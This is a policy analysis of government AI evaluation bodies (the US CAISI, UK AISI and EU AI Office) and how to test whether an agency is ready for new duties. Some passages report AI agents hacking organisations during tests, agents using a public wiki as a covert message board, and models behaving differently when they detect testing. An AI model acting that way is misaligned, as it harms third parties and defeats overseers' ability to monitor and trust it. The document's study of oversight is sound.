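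The decision to restore access also came from outside CAISI. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access. An official at the National Economic Council argued for terms the industry would prefer. Transformer describes the episode as a struggle among people with influence over the president, and concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the result. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

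Much of this rests on anonymous sources, and CAISI may have had more influence than they knew. For example, Fall's technical meetings could have shaped the security plan that Lutnick accepted. The publishing ban prevents anyone outside government from checking this by comparing CAISI's test results with the decisions that followed.

In this case, CAISI could test the models, and export control officials in the same department could order a company to withdraw them. But no law required those officials to ask CAISI for its findings, wait for them or explain a decision that ignored them. Giving CAISI more engineers would not have changed that. The CAISI bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would not change it either, because it would mostly write the centre's existing work into law.

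CAISI's judgement should not necessarily have settled the matter. Blocking a model also affects trade, foreign relations and the users who depend on it, and elected politicians are entitled to weigh those effects. But outsiders can't tell whether the politicians disagreed with the technical findings, accepted them but gave other concerns more weight, or never read them.

In July the White House announced the next big initiative, Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating information about software vulnerabilities. The list of participating bodies named the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security but again not CAISI.

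### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed an order renaming AI "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). At the same event, the administration presented a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were complying.

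Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

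The task force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. Trump's announcement did not give it a laboratory or any legal power over companies. Only Congress can give a presidential task force such power, though its members can use the powers of the agencies they run. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can already sue a company that deceives consumers about its product.

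The announcement did not explain how the Force would use CAISI, and the Associated Press does not name anyone from the centre among the Force's members. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI for an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, replying instead that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers.

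On 12 October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work for Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. CAISI's senior staff may then work for Kratsios and Cairncross while a third White House official, Clayton, coordinates AI policy across government and the centre's acting director remains at NIST. The centre also has a role in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release.

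Critics of the move worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that a position near the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision makes their case reasonable, since CAISI had little influence inside NIST. But Kratsios and Cairncross had already helped manage the centre for about two months when it lost the right to publish, so closer ties have not protected its independence so far. If supporters are right, the centre should soon have a permanent director, a larger budget and a visible role in decisions about particular models.

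### Money, political position or legal status?

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | £60 million planned | About $15 million, including a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Head | Interim director from GCHQ | Acting director who also runs NIST |
| Flaws credited in 2026 reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several in each report | None |
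| Assessments of particular models | Still publishes research and evaluations | Stopped publishing in June 2026 |
| Power over companies | None | None |

AISI has much more money than CAISI, so it can afford separate teams for cyberattacks, biological misuse and human control of AI, along with priority access to public supercomputers. It is also distributing more than £15 million in research grants, which is more than CAISI's entire funding for 2026, though the grants probably cover several years. With more people looking, AISI should find more flaws, so the gap in the 2026 model reports is roughly what one would expect from the two budgets.

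But a lack of money doesn't explain why CAISI's position got worse. Its funding was no lower in 2026 than in 2025, when it found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and published its work on DeepSeek. Including the loan, its funding was higher. CAISI also seems to have had enough staff to test Anthropic's models in June before the ban. The problem in that case was that its results had little influence.

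An institute's political position fits the timing much better. The White House removed Burns, the administration stopped the reports, and other officials made the big decisions. AISI has kept the support of both Conservative and Labour governments, and its chief technology officer can speak directly to the prime minister. A permanent director does not seem to be the deciding factor, because AISI has worked under an interim one since September 2025.

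CAISI moved closer to the White House during 2026 and lost influence over its own work, so being near the head of government is not enough either. AISI's advantage seems to be that political leaders want its findings, and CAISI cannot get that by moving closer to the White House.

The comparison is also less fair to CAISI because the two governments face different choices. Most of the companies that AISI tests are American, so a harsh finding does British ministers little harm. The White House has to deal with those companies as employers, military suppliers, political allies and sometimes opponents. No British government has yet had to decide whether to ban a leading model against the wishes of its own ministers and industry, and AISI's influence might look weaker after such a case.

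The two institutes have nearly the same legal status, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Neither has a statute of its own or any power over companies. The lack of a statute may explain why CAISI changed so quickly, since no law set out its duties and the administration could change what it published and who ran it within weeks. A future prime minister who disliked AISI's findings could likewise cut its budget or stop its reports without asking Parliament for a new law.

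Transformer argues that a statute would help protect CAISI from a hostile administration and make it more attractive to recruits. That is probably right, but the protection would be partial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a statute and its own funding source, and the Trump administration still tried to dismiss most of its staff. A law that only established CAISI would not have kept Burns in the job or the assessments public. A duty to publish results by a set date, except for details that could help attackers, would be more useful because Congress and the courts could see when officials had broken it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, expected none of the AI bills then before Congress to pass in 2026.

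Money therefore explains much of the difference in how many flaws the two bodies find, and political support explains most of the difference in what happens to the findings. This judgement is based on two cases and relies heavily on journalists' accounts of CAISI, because little of its recent work is public.

### What voluntary access can and cannot secure

A government can learn a great deal about advanced models without forcing companies to cooperate, as AISI has done. Companies have given its staff early access, discussed their development methods with them and fixed flaws they reported. In return, AISI does skilled testing for free and can draw on the security agencies' knowledge, which private testers lack. A developer that wants to sell to governments or banks may also value having an official body examine its model.

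These incentives work best when a flaw is quick and easy to fix. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day and had good reason to, because hackers might have found the same flaws. If an institute found that a model was too dangerous to release, the company might lose months of sales by waiting while its competitors carried on, and neither institute could make it wait. There is no public case in which either institute's findings alone led a company to abandon a major release. This could have happened privately, and testers may sometimes have persuaded a company to delay or limit a release, but a voluntary system leaves no reliable record of such decisions.

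When access is voluntary, the company also decides how long the testers have, which version they see and whether they can study the model with its safeguards turned off. A few days with a nearly finished model may be enough to find a way around a filter, but not to learn whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Even if the testers miss something under those conditions, the company can tell the public that a government institute examined its model.

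Another gap is that companies can refuse to take part. Governments can test downloadable models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, they can only use the public version after release, like any other customer. They can't examine the more capable models that companies use internally, or even be sure how many exist.

Some AI companies want stronger outside testing. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. After the ban on Anthropic's models ended, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent, industry-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The companies may believe in outside testing, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer predictable checks by specialists to a sudden export ban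 that a handful of officials can impose and lift within a month.

The simplest way to close many of these gaps would be a narrow legal duty on companies. The law could require them to tell the institute about a new frontier model, hand it over a set number of weeks before release and respond in writing to the findings. AISI probably has enough staff and computing power to handle this for a small number of developers. CAISI would need more people first, since a legal right to see every model is of little use to an office that has time to test only a few. Neither institute could stop a release under this arrangement, so ministers or the White House would still have to decide what to do about a worrying result.

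## Was the EU AI Office ready when its powers took effect?

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. When it gained them on 2 August 2026, it had enough staff to start questioning the companies that make general-purpose models, but it had struggled to get access to some of the models it was supposed to test. Preparations for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were much further behind. Technical standards were unfinished and many countries had been late to appoint regulators, so lawmakers had just postponed those rules to December 2027 or later.

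### Switching on a law by calendar

EU lawmakers passed the whole AI Act in 2024 and included a start date for each part. Two years later they moved some of those dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The Commission sets up the AI Office |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices begin |
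| 2 August 2025 | Makers of new general-purpose models must comply with their duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, and chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties reach models that were on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems, 16 months later than first planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into products that certain other EU laws cover |

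Older models get extra time to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. This probably matters little, because leading developers replace their models within months.

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the Office relied on a voluntary code of practice. It had led the drafting of the code, which came into use along with the duties. The code turns the Act's broad requirements into specific practices on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, Soares reported. The Commission told signatories that it would trust them more, and that other companies should expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. This should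 help a small office decide which companies to examine first.

The Office's staff also held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them after August 2026, using formal powers when they were not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes that year's supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the EU, so this is the view from the companies' side.

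In the months before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The Office could not yet compel companies to provide access, so its staff spent part of their preparation year without the models they most needed to practise on. This supports the case for granting powers over information and access early.

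Some of the Office's scientific support also arrived late. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only around the time enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to dangerous models and help evaluate them, had only recently met for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking when the Office would set up the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives civil society a formal voice, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026).

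### What the Office can do to a company

The Office's powers over makers of general-purpose models become more severe in steps, set out in four articles of the Act:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or the scientific panel raises an alert. It can use outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
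3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office does the investigating, and the Commission formally imposes the fine.

A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These fines protect the first two steps, which the later ones depend on.

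The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a company before evaluating its model or ordering any measures. If the company offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. According to Lawfare, EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way. The procedure could save a small office years of litigation, provided its staff know enough to recognize when a promise is too vague to be useful.

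The Commission enforces these rules itself, whereas privacy enforcement against many technology companies depends on one national regulator, Ireland's. But the AI Office could also become a bottleneck if it has too few staff.

### How many people work there?

Published figures for the AI Office's size in mid-2026 range from 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups of staff. The largest figure covers all six of the office's units, including people who promote AI research and business use. The two units that do most of the supervision are AI safety, which studies the most advanced models, and regulation and compliance. Soares puts their staff at 38 and 34, or 72 together. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the total at 71.

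The Next Web's figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates advanced models probably refers to the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports an earlier answer to the European Parliament that put the unit's staff at more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. A few may have left since then, or officials may have counted differently. Chloé Touzet's estimate that about 35 people work on enforcement is harder to match, since it could refer to either unit or to the enforcement staff across both.

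The new team planned for the Office did not exist when its powers took effect. Two days before enforcement began, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office. But those posts still needed money from the 2027 budget, and according to Politis, about 40 would become available during 2027. The planned posts are separate from the 38 people already in the AI safety unit. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives another figure, 53 hires to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox. It is unclear how far these overlap with the 38 planned posts.

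The Office had started small and grown quickly. It had about 85 staff when Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called for more than 200 people to implement the Act. Transformer blamed the Office's later difficulty in hiring on low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities.

| Date | Number | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office | Voss |
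| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | More than 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit evaluating advanced models | The Next Web |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole Office | Soares |
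| 30 July 2026 | 72 | AI safety plus regulation and compliance | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | About 35 | Staff working on enforcement, by Touzet's estimate | Soares |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Planned extra posts | Politis |

If all the planned posts are filled, the two units will have about 110 people, well short of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for 2030. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget too small for the enforcement work ahead. Lawfare gives no estimate of how many people each task would need, so the figure of 160 is more useful as a rough measure of the gap than as a precise target.

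Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including Voss, made a similar complaint in May 2026. They told the Commission that the Office's planned resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published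 the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

Most of the August requests went to companies that were not already in informal talks with the Office, according to Cornelißen. This was a sensible use of a small staff, since the Office had already learned something about the companies it was talking to. But as a result, the companies with the most capable models may have faced less formal scrutiny at first.

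Events soon tested the informal approach. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

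On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to Mythos, so these tests are not evidence that the AI Office had used its power to demand a model.

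In October Virkkunen revealed that the Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic too. It had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could now open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On the record, it said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

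The legal basis for these cases is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubted in October that the Act allows this. If the lawyers are right, hiring more engineers would not enable the Office to penalise the companies for these incidents. A longer preparation period would have helped only if officials had noticed the gap in the Act and lawmakers had closed it.

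The AI Office's pace so far does not suggest that it was unready. Lawfare compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger and had experience from competition cases, so the AI Office has done reasonably well to reach a similar point in four months.

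The AI Office has also faced political pressure. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the Commission later drops or softens a case against an American AI developer, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it did so because of the evidence, the law or political pressure.

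For general-purpose models, the Office was ready to ask questions and judge the answers. It has not yet shown that it can carry out a compulsory evaluation of a leading model or defend a fine in court, and on 2 August it probably had too few staff to do either in cases involving several companies at once.

### National authorities and standards ran late

Many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on organisations other than the AI Office, and national authorities supervise most of these systems. An AI system is a product built for some purpose using an AI model, which is the general technology. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example by helping to decide who gets a job or a loan.

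Each country had until August 2025 to choose its authorities. *Europe Wrote the Rules on AI. Now It Must Enforce Them* cites a 2025 survey in which only eight of the 27 had named one. Ireland published the outline of its AI bill only in February 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Neither is a strong source, but official documents also point to delays. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to extend the deadline or have the Commission wait before taking legal action against countries that missed it. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint their authorities and give them enough resources.

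The technical standards were also late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure its accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the details, which is expected to take up to three years. A company that follows an official standard can generally presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it must work out its own method without knowing whether the regulator will accept it.

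### The case for delay and the case against

The Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to wait until the standards were ready. Ireland argued for fixed dates because companies could plan for them. Negotiators for the Parliament and national governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the final law set the dates as December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave countries until August 2027 to open a national sandbox for testing AI under supervision, according to the European Parliament.

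The best argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to obey rules before the details existed and before some countries had appointed regulators. Many would have paid consultants to guess at the requirements, then paid again once the standards were published. Voss, who negotiated for the centre-right EPP Group, also wanted to spare businesses duplicate rules where a product already falls under another safety law. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, warned that short deadlines for labelling AI-generated content could force "premature implementations", and the argument applies equally to high-risk systems.

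Opponents replied that the public would suffer because others were late. In April 2026, 41 organisations and experts asked lawmakers to reject the Omnibus and implement the Act without delay (EDRi's *EU lawmakers must safeguard the AI Act* (2026)). During the delay, companies can keep using hiring and credit systems that don't meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though older laws on privacy and discrimination still apply. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, and governments may learn from it that missing a deadline brings an extension.

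The signatories also objected to changes in the public database of high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register a system they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the national governments restored that requirement in their drafts but left out some details, including the company's reasons for exempting the system. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) argues that this would make oversight harder. This objection is stronger than the one about timing, because registration needs neither finished standards nor a large inspectorate and would show regulators where to look first.

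The high-risk rules were not ready for August 2026, and some delay was reasonable. Starting on time would have repeated the mistake England made with its building regulator, which began work before it could properly explain how to apply. But a fixed new date does not make anyone finish the standards or fund a regulator. Lawmakers could have kept the simpler duties, such as registration and record-keeping, on the original timetable and postponed only those that needed the standards.

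The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that national authorities will still supervise some of these systems. Putting this work in Brussels makes sense when the same company makes the product and the model, because one team can examine both. But the staff who must question OpenAI and Anthropic about their models now also have to supervise many of those companies' products, and most of the extra posts have not yet been filled.

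## How can a government tell that an agency is ready for a new duty?

EU law sets the dates when the AI Office's duties begin but includes no test of whether the Office can carry them out. Two older fields have such tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national medicines regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews countries that want to build their first nuclear power plant.

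### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO's checklist, the Global Benchmarking Tool, divides a regulator's work into eight functions (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020, *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*). These are approving products, monitoring side effects, policing the market, licensing companies, inspecting them, testing products in laboratories, overseeing clinical trials and releasing batches of vaccines. A ninth heading covers the national system as a whole. The nine headings contain 268 items on subjects such as legal powers, leadership, staff and money. Assessors mark each item as not implemented, in progress, partly implemented or fully implemented.

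The marks produce a maturity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 country has some elements of a regulatory system, and a level 2 country performs the essential functions only partially. Level 3, the target for most countries, means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system. Level 4 regulators perform at an advanced level and keep improving. The overall level is that of the weakest function, so a regulator at level 2 for inspection and level 3 for everything else is at level 2 overall.

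A regulator grades itself first, and international assessors then check the result. In 2021, 17 experts from other countries' regulators and six WHO representatives spent ten days assessing Singapore's regulator on eight functions and 251 items, according to *From benchmarking to global leadership*. Many regulators have only their own grades. In Africa, 18 countries had been through WHO's official process by 2024 and 33 had graded themselves. Vandy, Samai and colleagues (2026), in *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, warn that self-grading is not equivalent to the official process.

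Even an official level 3 rating does not prove that a regulator does its job well. A WHO official interviewed for *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024) said the benchmark "was never designed to be used for performance assessment". It is meant to show regulators what to improve. WHO (2021) therefore created another stage for regulators whose decisions other countries may want to rely on. To become a "WHO-listed authority", a regulator needs level 3 overall, level 4 in the functions it wants listed, and a separate evaluation of how consistently it has performed them. The first listing lasts five years, and WHO can withdraw it.

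### How the IAEA reviews nuclear newcomers

The IAEA's *Milestones Approach* sets out three phases for the 10 to 15 years between a country first considering nuclear power and running a reactor. The country should be ready to make an informed commitment to nuclear power by the end of phase 1, to invite bids or negotiate a contract by the end of phase 2, and to operate the plant by the end of phase 3. Each phase requires progress on the same 19 issues, which include nuclear law, the regulator, staff training, the electricity grid and radioactive waste.

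A country can ask the IAEA to review its progress near the end of each phase. IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* describes the procedure:

1. The country writes a self-evaluation on all 19 issues, with supporting evidence, eight to twelve months before the main visit.
2. IAEA staff check the evidence and agree the terms of the visit.
3. A team of eight to eleven experts, who should each have at least 15 years' experience, interviews officials and makes recommendations.
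4. The country draws up an action plan, and reviewers return 18 to 30 months later to see what it has done.

IAEA reviewers do not certify that a country is ready, an IAEA official stressed in The New Times' *What IAEA's review means for Rwanda's nuclear ambitions*. Some governments ask for a review early, knowing they have gaps, because they want help with a plan. Others wait until nearly everything is done and use the review to show that they can move on.

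By April 2020 the IAEA had carried out 30 of these reviews in 21 countries. Governments often cited laws as evidence that they had met conditions that required practical work, but the IAEA replied that "the law itself cannot ensure that the regulatory body is prepared". Reviewers wanted to see recruitment, training and published rules instead. They also found that power plant projects sometimes advanced faster than the institutions meant to oversee them, and every phase 2 review called for more work on staffing.

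### Do good grades predict good work?

Researchers have barely tested how a government can tell that an agency is ready for a new duty. The most direct evidence comes from *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025), which compared six African regulators at level 3. Most of those with data met their own targets for reviewing medicines in 2023, but Zimbabwe's full reviews of generic medicines took 31 months on average, against a target of 480 days for the whole process. The paper also reports that all six had too few staff for their duties, a notable admission because several of its authors work for these regulators.

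These results don't show that the benchmark failed. The list of six is from June 2024, so Zimbabwe's 2023 figures may describe its regulator before it reached level 3. South African applications waited about a year in a queue, but the country's level 3 covered only vaccines. South Africa reported an average of 240 working days, or roughly 11 months, from receiving an application for a generic to approving it after a full review, so that figure probably leaves out at least part of the year in the queue. An AI agency could make its waiting times look short in the same way, by counting only from the day an evaluator opens the file.

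The quality of medicines on sale is closer to what the public cares about. *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues, 2026) pooled 123 studies of malaria medicines and medicines for mothers and children. The failure rate was 23.6% in Ghana and 21.0% in Nigeria, but 5.7% in Rwanda and 5.2% in Tanzania. All four countries are now at level 3 for medicines. But the studies date from 2010 to 2025, and Rwanda reached level 3 only in 2024, so reaching that level can't explain much of its low rate. Rusatira and colleagues call for research on what changes when a country moves up a level.

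Japan is the best-known warning from nuclear power. In 2007 the IAEA reviewed Japan's regulators through a different service, one for existing regulators. The reviewers commended Japan for updating its laws and institutions, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. Four years later an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima. Claims Journal (2016) reports that investigators blamed complacency and collusion between regulators and the industry, among other failings.

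A review does little good if nobody has to respond to it. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan notes that the 2007 review was limited in scope and that Japan did not apply for a follow-up. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator quoted in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), said the 2007 reviewers had raised a problem with inspections and Japan never acted on it. In 2016, a new IAEA team was still asking for better inspection skills.

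In a more successful case, the United Arab Emirates followed the Milestones approach and connected its first reactor to the grid in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries*. This one case doesn't show that the reviews caused the success, and failures may be harder to find. *Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building* warns that poor benchmarking results may go unreported. Both systems are good at finding gaps, but a pass is weak evidence that an agency will perform well.

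### A readiness test for AI duties

A test for AI agencies can borrow several features from these systems. It should judge each duty separately, because an agency that can read safety reports may be far from ready to approve models. The weakest condition should decide the result, as in WHO's grading, since even excellent engineers can't test a model without access to it. Outside assessors should judge the agency mainly on work it has done, including trial runs, and give little weight to laws and plans.

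The table applies this to four duties. Its numbers are examples, and a government would have to set its own based on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Condition | Gathering information | Evaluation | Approval | Emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff | Analysts read every filing within 30 days | At least two people can run each type of test | Enough evaluators to meet deadlines in a busy month | A trained team is on call at all hours |
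| Secure access | Storage that hired hackers have failed to break into | The version due for release, with safeguards on and off | The same, plus a check that the company sells the version tested | A way to confirm that a company has withdrawn a model |
| Computing power | Enough to search all filings | Enough to run every test in full | Enough for several models at once | Some set aside for immediate use |
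| Repeatable results | Two analysts draw the same facts from a filing | A second team repeats the test without seeing the first result, and agrees | Two teams make the same decision on borderline models | A quick test agrees with the full one on past models |
| Speed | Analysis is ready before the company's next release | Results arrive before release | 95% of decisions are on time | Staff can issue an order within 24 hours in a surprise exercise |
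| Legal support | Lawyers can defend a demand for documents | Contracts or legal powers cover access and secrecy | Criteria are public, and lawyers can defend a refusal | Lawyers have checked draft orders in advance |
| Appeals | Companies can contest an excessive demand | Companies can correct factual errors before publication | An independent body hears appeals by a deadline | A judge reviews the order within days while it stays in force |
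| Conflicts of interest | Staff own no shares in AI companies | Nobody tests a recent employer's model | The agency's fees don't depend on its decision | Officials record who asked for the order and why |

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. AI agencies recruit many of their best testers from the companies they test. If an office's only specialist in biological weapons recently left OpenAI, a strict conflict-of-interest rule leaves nobody to test OpenAI's models for that danger, so the office lacks the staff for that duty.

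Repeatable results can still be wrong, because two teams can make the same mistake. A better check is to have outside researchers prepare some models with hidden flaws and some without. Assessors can then count how many flaws the agency's staff find and how many sound models they wrongly flag. Auditors ran similar covert tests on American airport screeners. The test needs a fair number of models, because a team that misses a quarter of such flaws on average would still find all ten in a set of ten about 6% of the time.

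### A worked example: thirty models a year

Staffing is the easiest condition to get wrong, because a team can be big enough on paper and still keep everyone waiting. Suppose that an agency must evaluate every new frontier model before release. All the numbers here are invented:

- 30 models arrive each year.
- Each takes 24 person-weeks to evaluate.
- One evaluator supplies 40 productive weeks a year, after holidays, training and meetings.

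Evaluating 30 models a year at 24 person-weeks each takes 720 person-weeks, which is exactly what 18 evaluators can supply if each works 40 weeks. A cautious government hires 20, who can evaluate about 33 models a year, which looks comfortable. With 24 evaluators, the agency could evaluate 40.

A simple queue model shows how different these two teams would be. The mean time a model spends with the agency, from arrival to result, is

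mean time in the system = 1 / (clearance rate − arrival rate)

With 20 evaluators, the time is 1 / (33.3 − 30), or 0.3 years (about 16 weeks). Increasing the staff by a fifth, to 24, cuts the time by two-thirds, to 1 / (40 − 30), or 0.1 years (about five weeks).

| Evaluators | Models cleared a year | Share of time in use | Mean time in the system | Share taking over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
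| 18 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| 19 | 31.7 | 95% | 31 weeks | 68% |
| 20 | 33.3 | 90% | 16 weeks | 46% |
| 24 | 40 | 75% | 5 weeks | 10% |

The long waits come from uneven demand. In a quiet month the evaluators run out of models to test, and they can't save the unused hours for later. In a busy month models pile up, and the agency can clear the backlog only with time that new arrivals don't need. A team of 20 has 10% of its time spare for this, and a team of 24 has 25%. A team of 18 works flat out and has none, so every backlog stays until demand happens to fall. The larger team's spare time keeps the wait short, though a finance ministry may see it as waste.

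The smaller team is also fragile. If one of its 20 evaluators resigns, the mean time roughly doubles to 31 weeks.

The formula rests on several assumptions. Models arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and evaluation times vary a good deal (technically, arrivals follow a Poisson process and evaluation times an exponential distribution). The whole team works on one model at a time, in order of arrival, and any evaluator can do any task. No company withdraws, no evaluation needs repeating, and the agency has been running long enough for the average to settle.

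Some real agencies would be faster than this and others slower. If every evaluation took the same effort, the 20-person team's mean time would fall to about nine weeks. If the team split into four groups of five, each evaluating its own AI model, the mean would rise to between 18 and 19 weeks. Waits would also be longer if companies hurried to match a rival's release, because arrivals would be more bunched, or if specialists couldn't do each other's work. A government can use the calculation to reject a staffing plan that only just covers the average workload, but shouldn't use it to promise a particular waiting time.

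### Would anyone believe the findings?

An agency could meet every condition in the test and still have little influence, because credibility depends on what other people think of its work. Opinion surveys would give a little evidence of this, but better evidence would come from how companies, courts and governments act when they have something to lose by trusting the agency.

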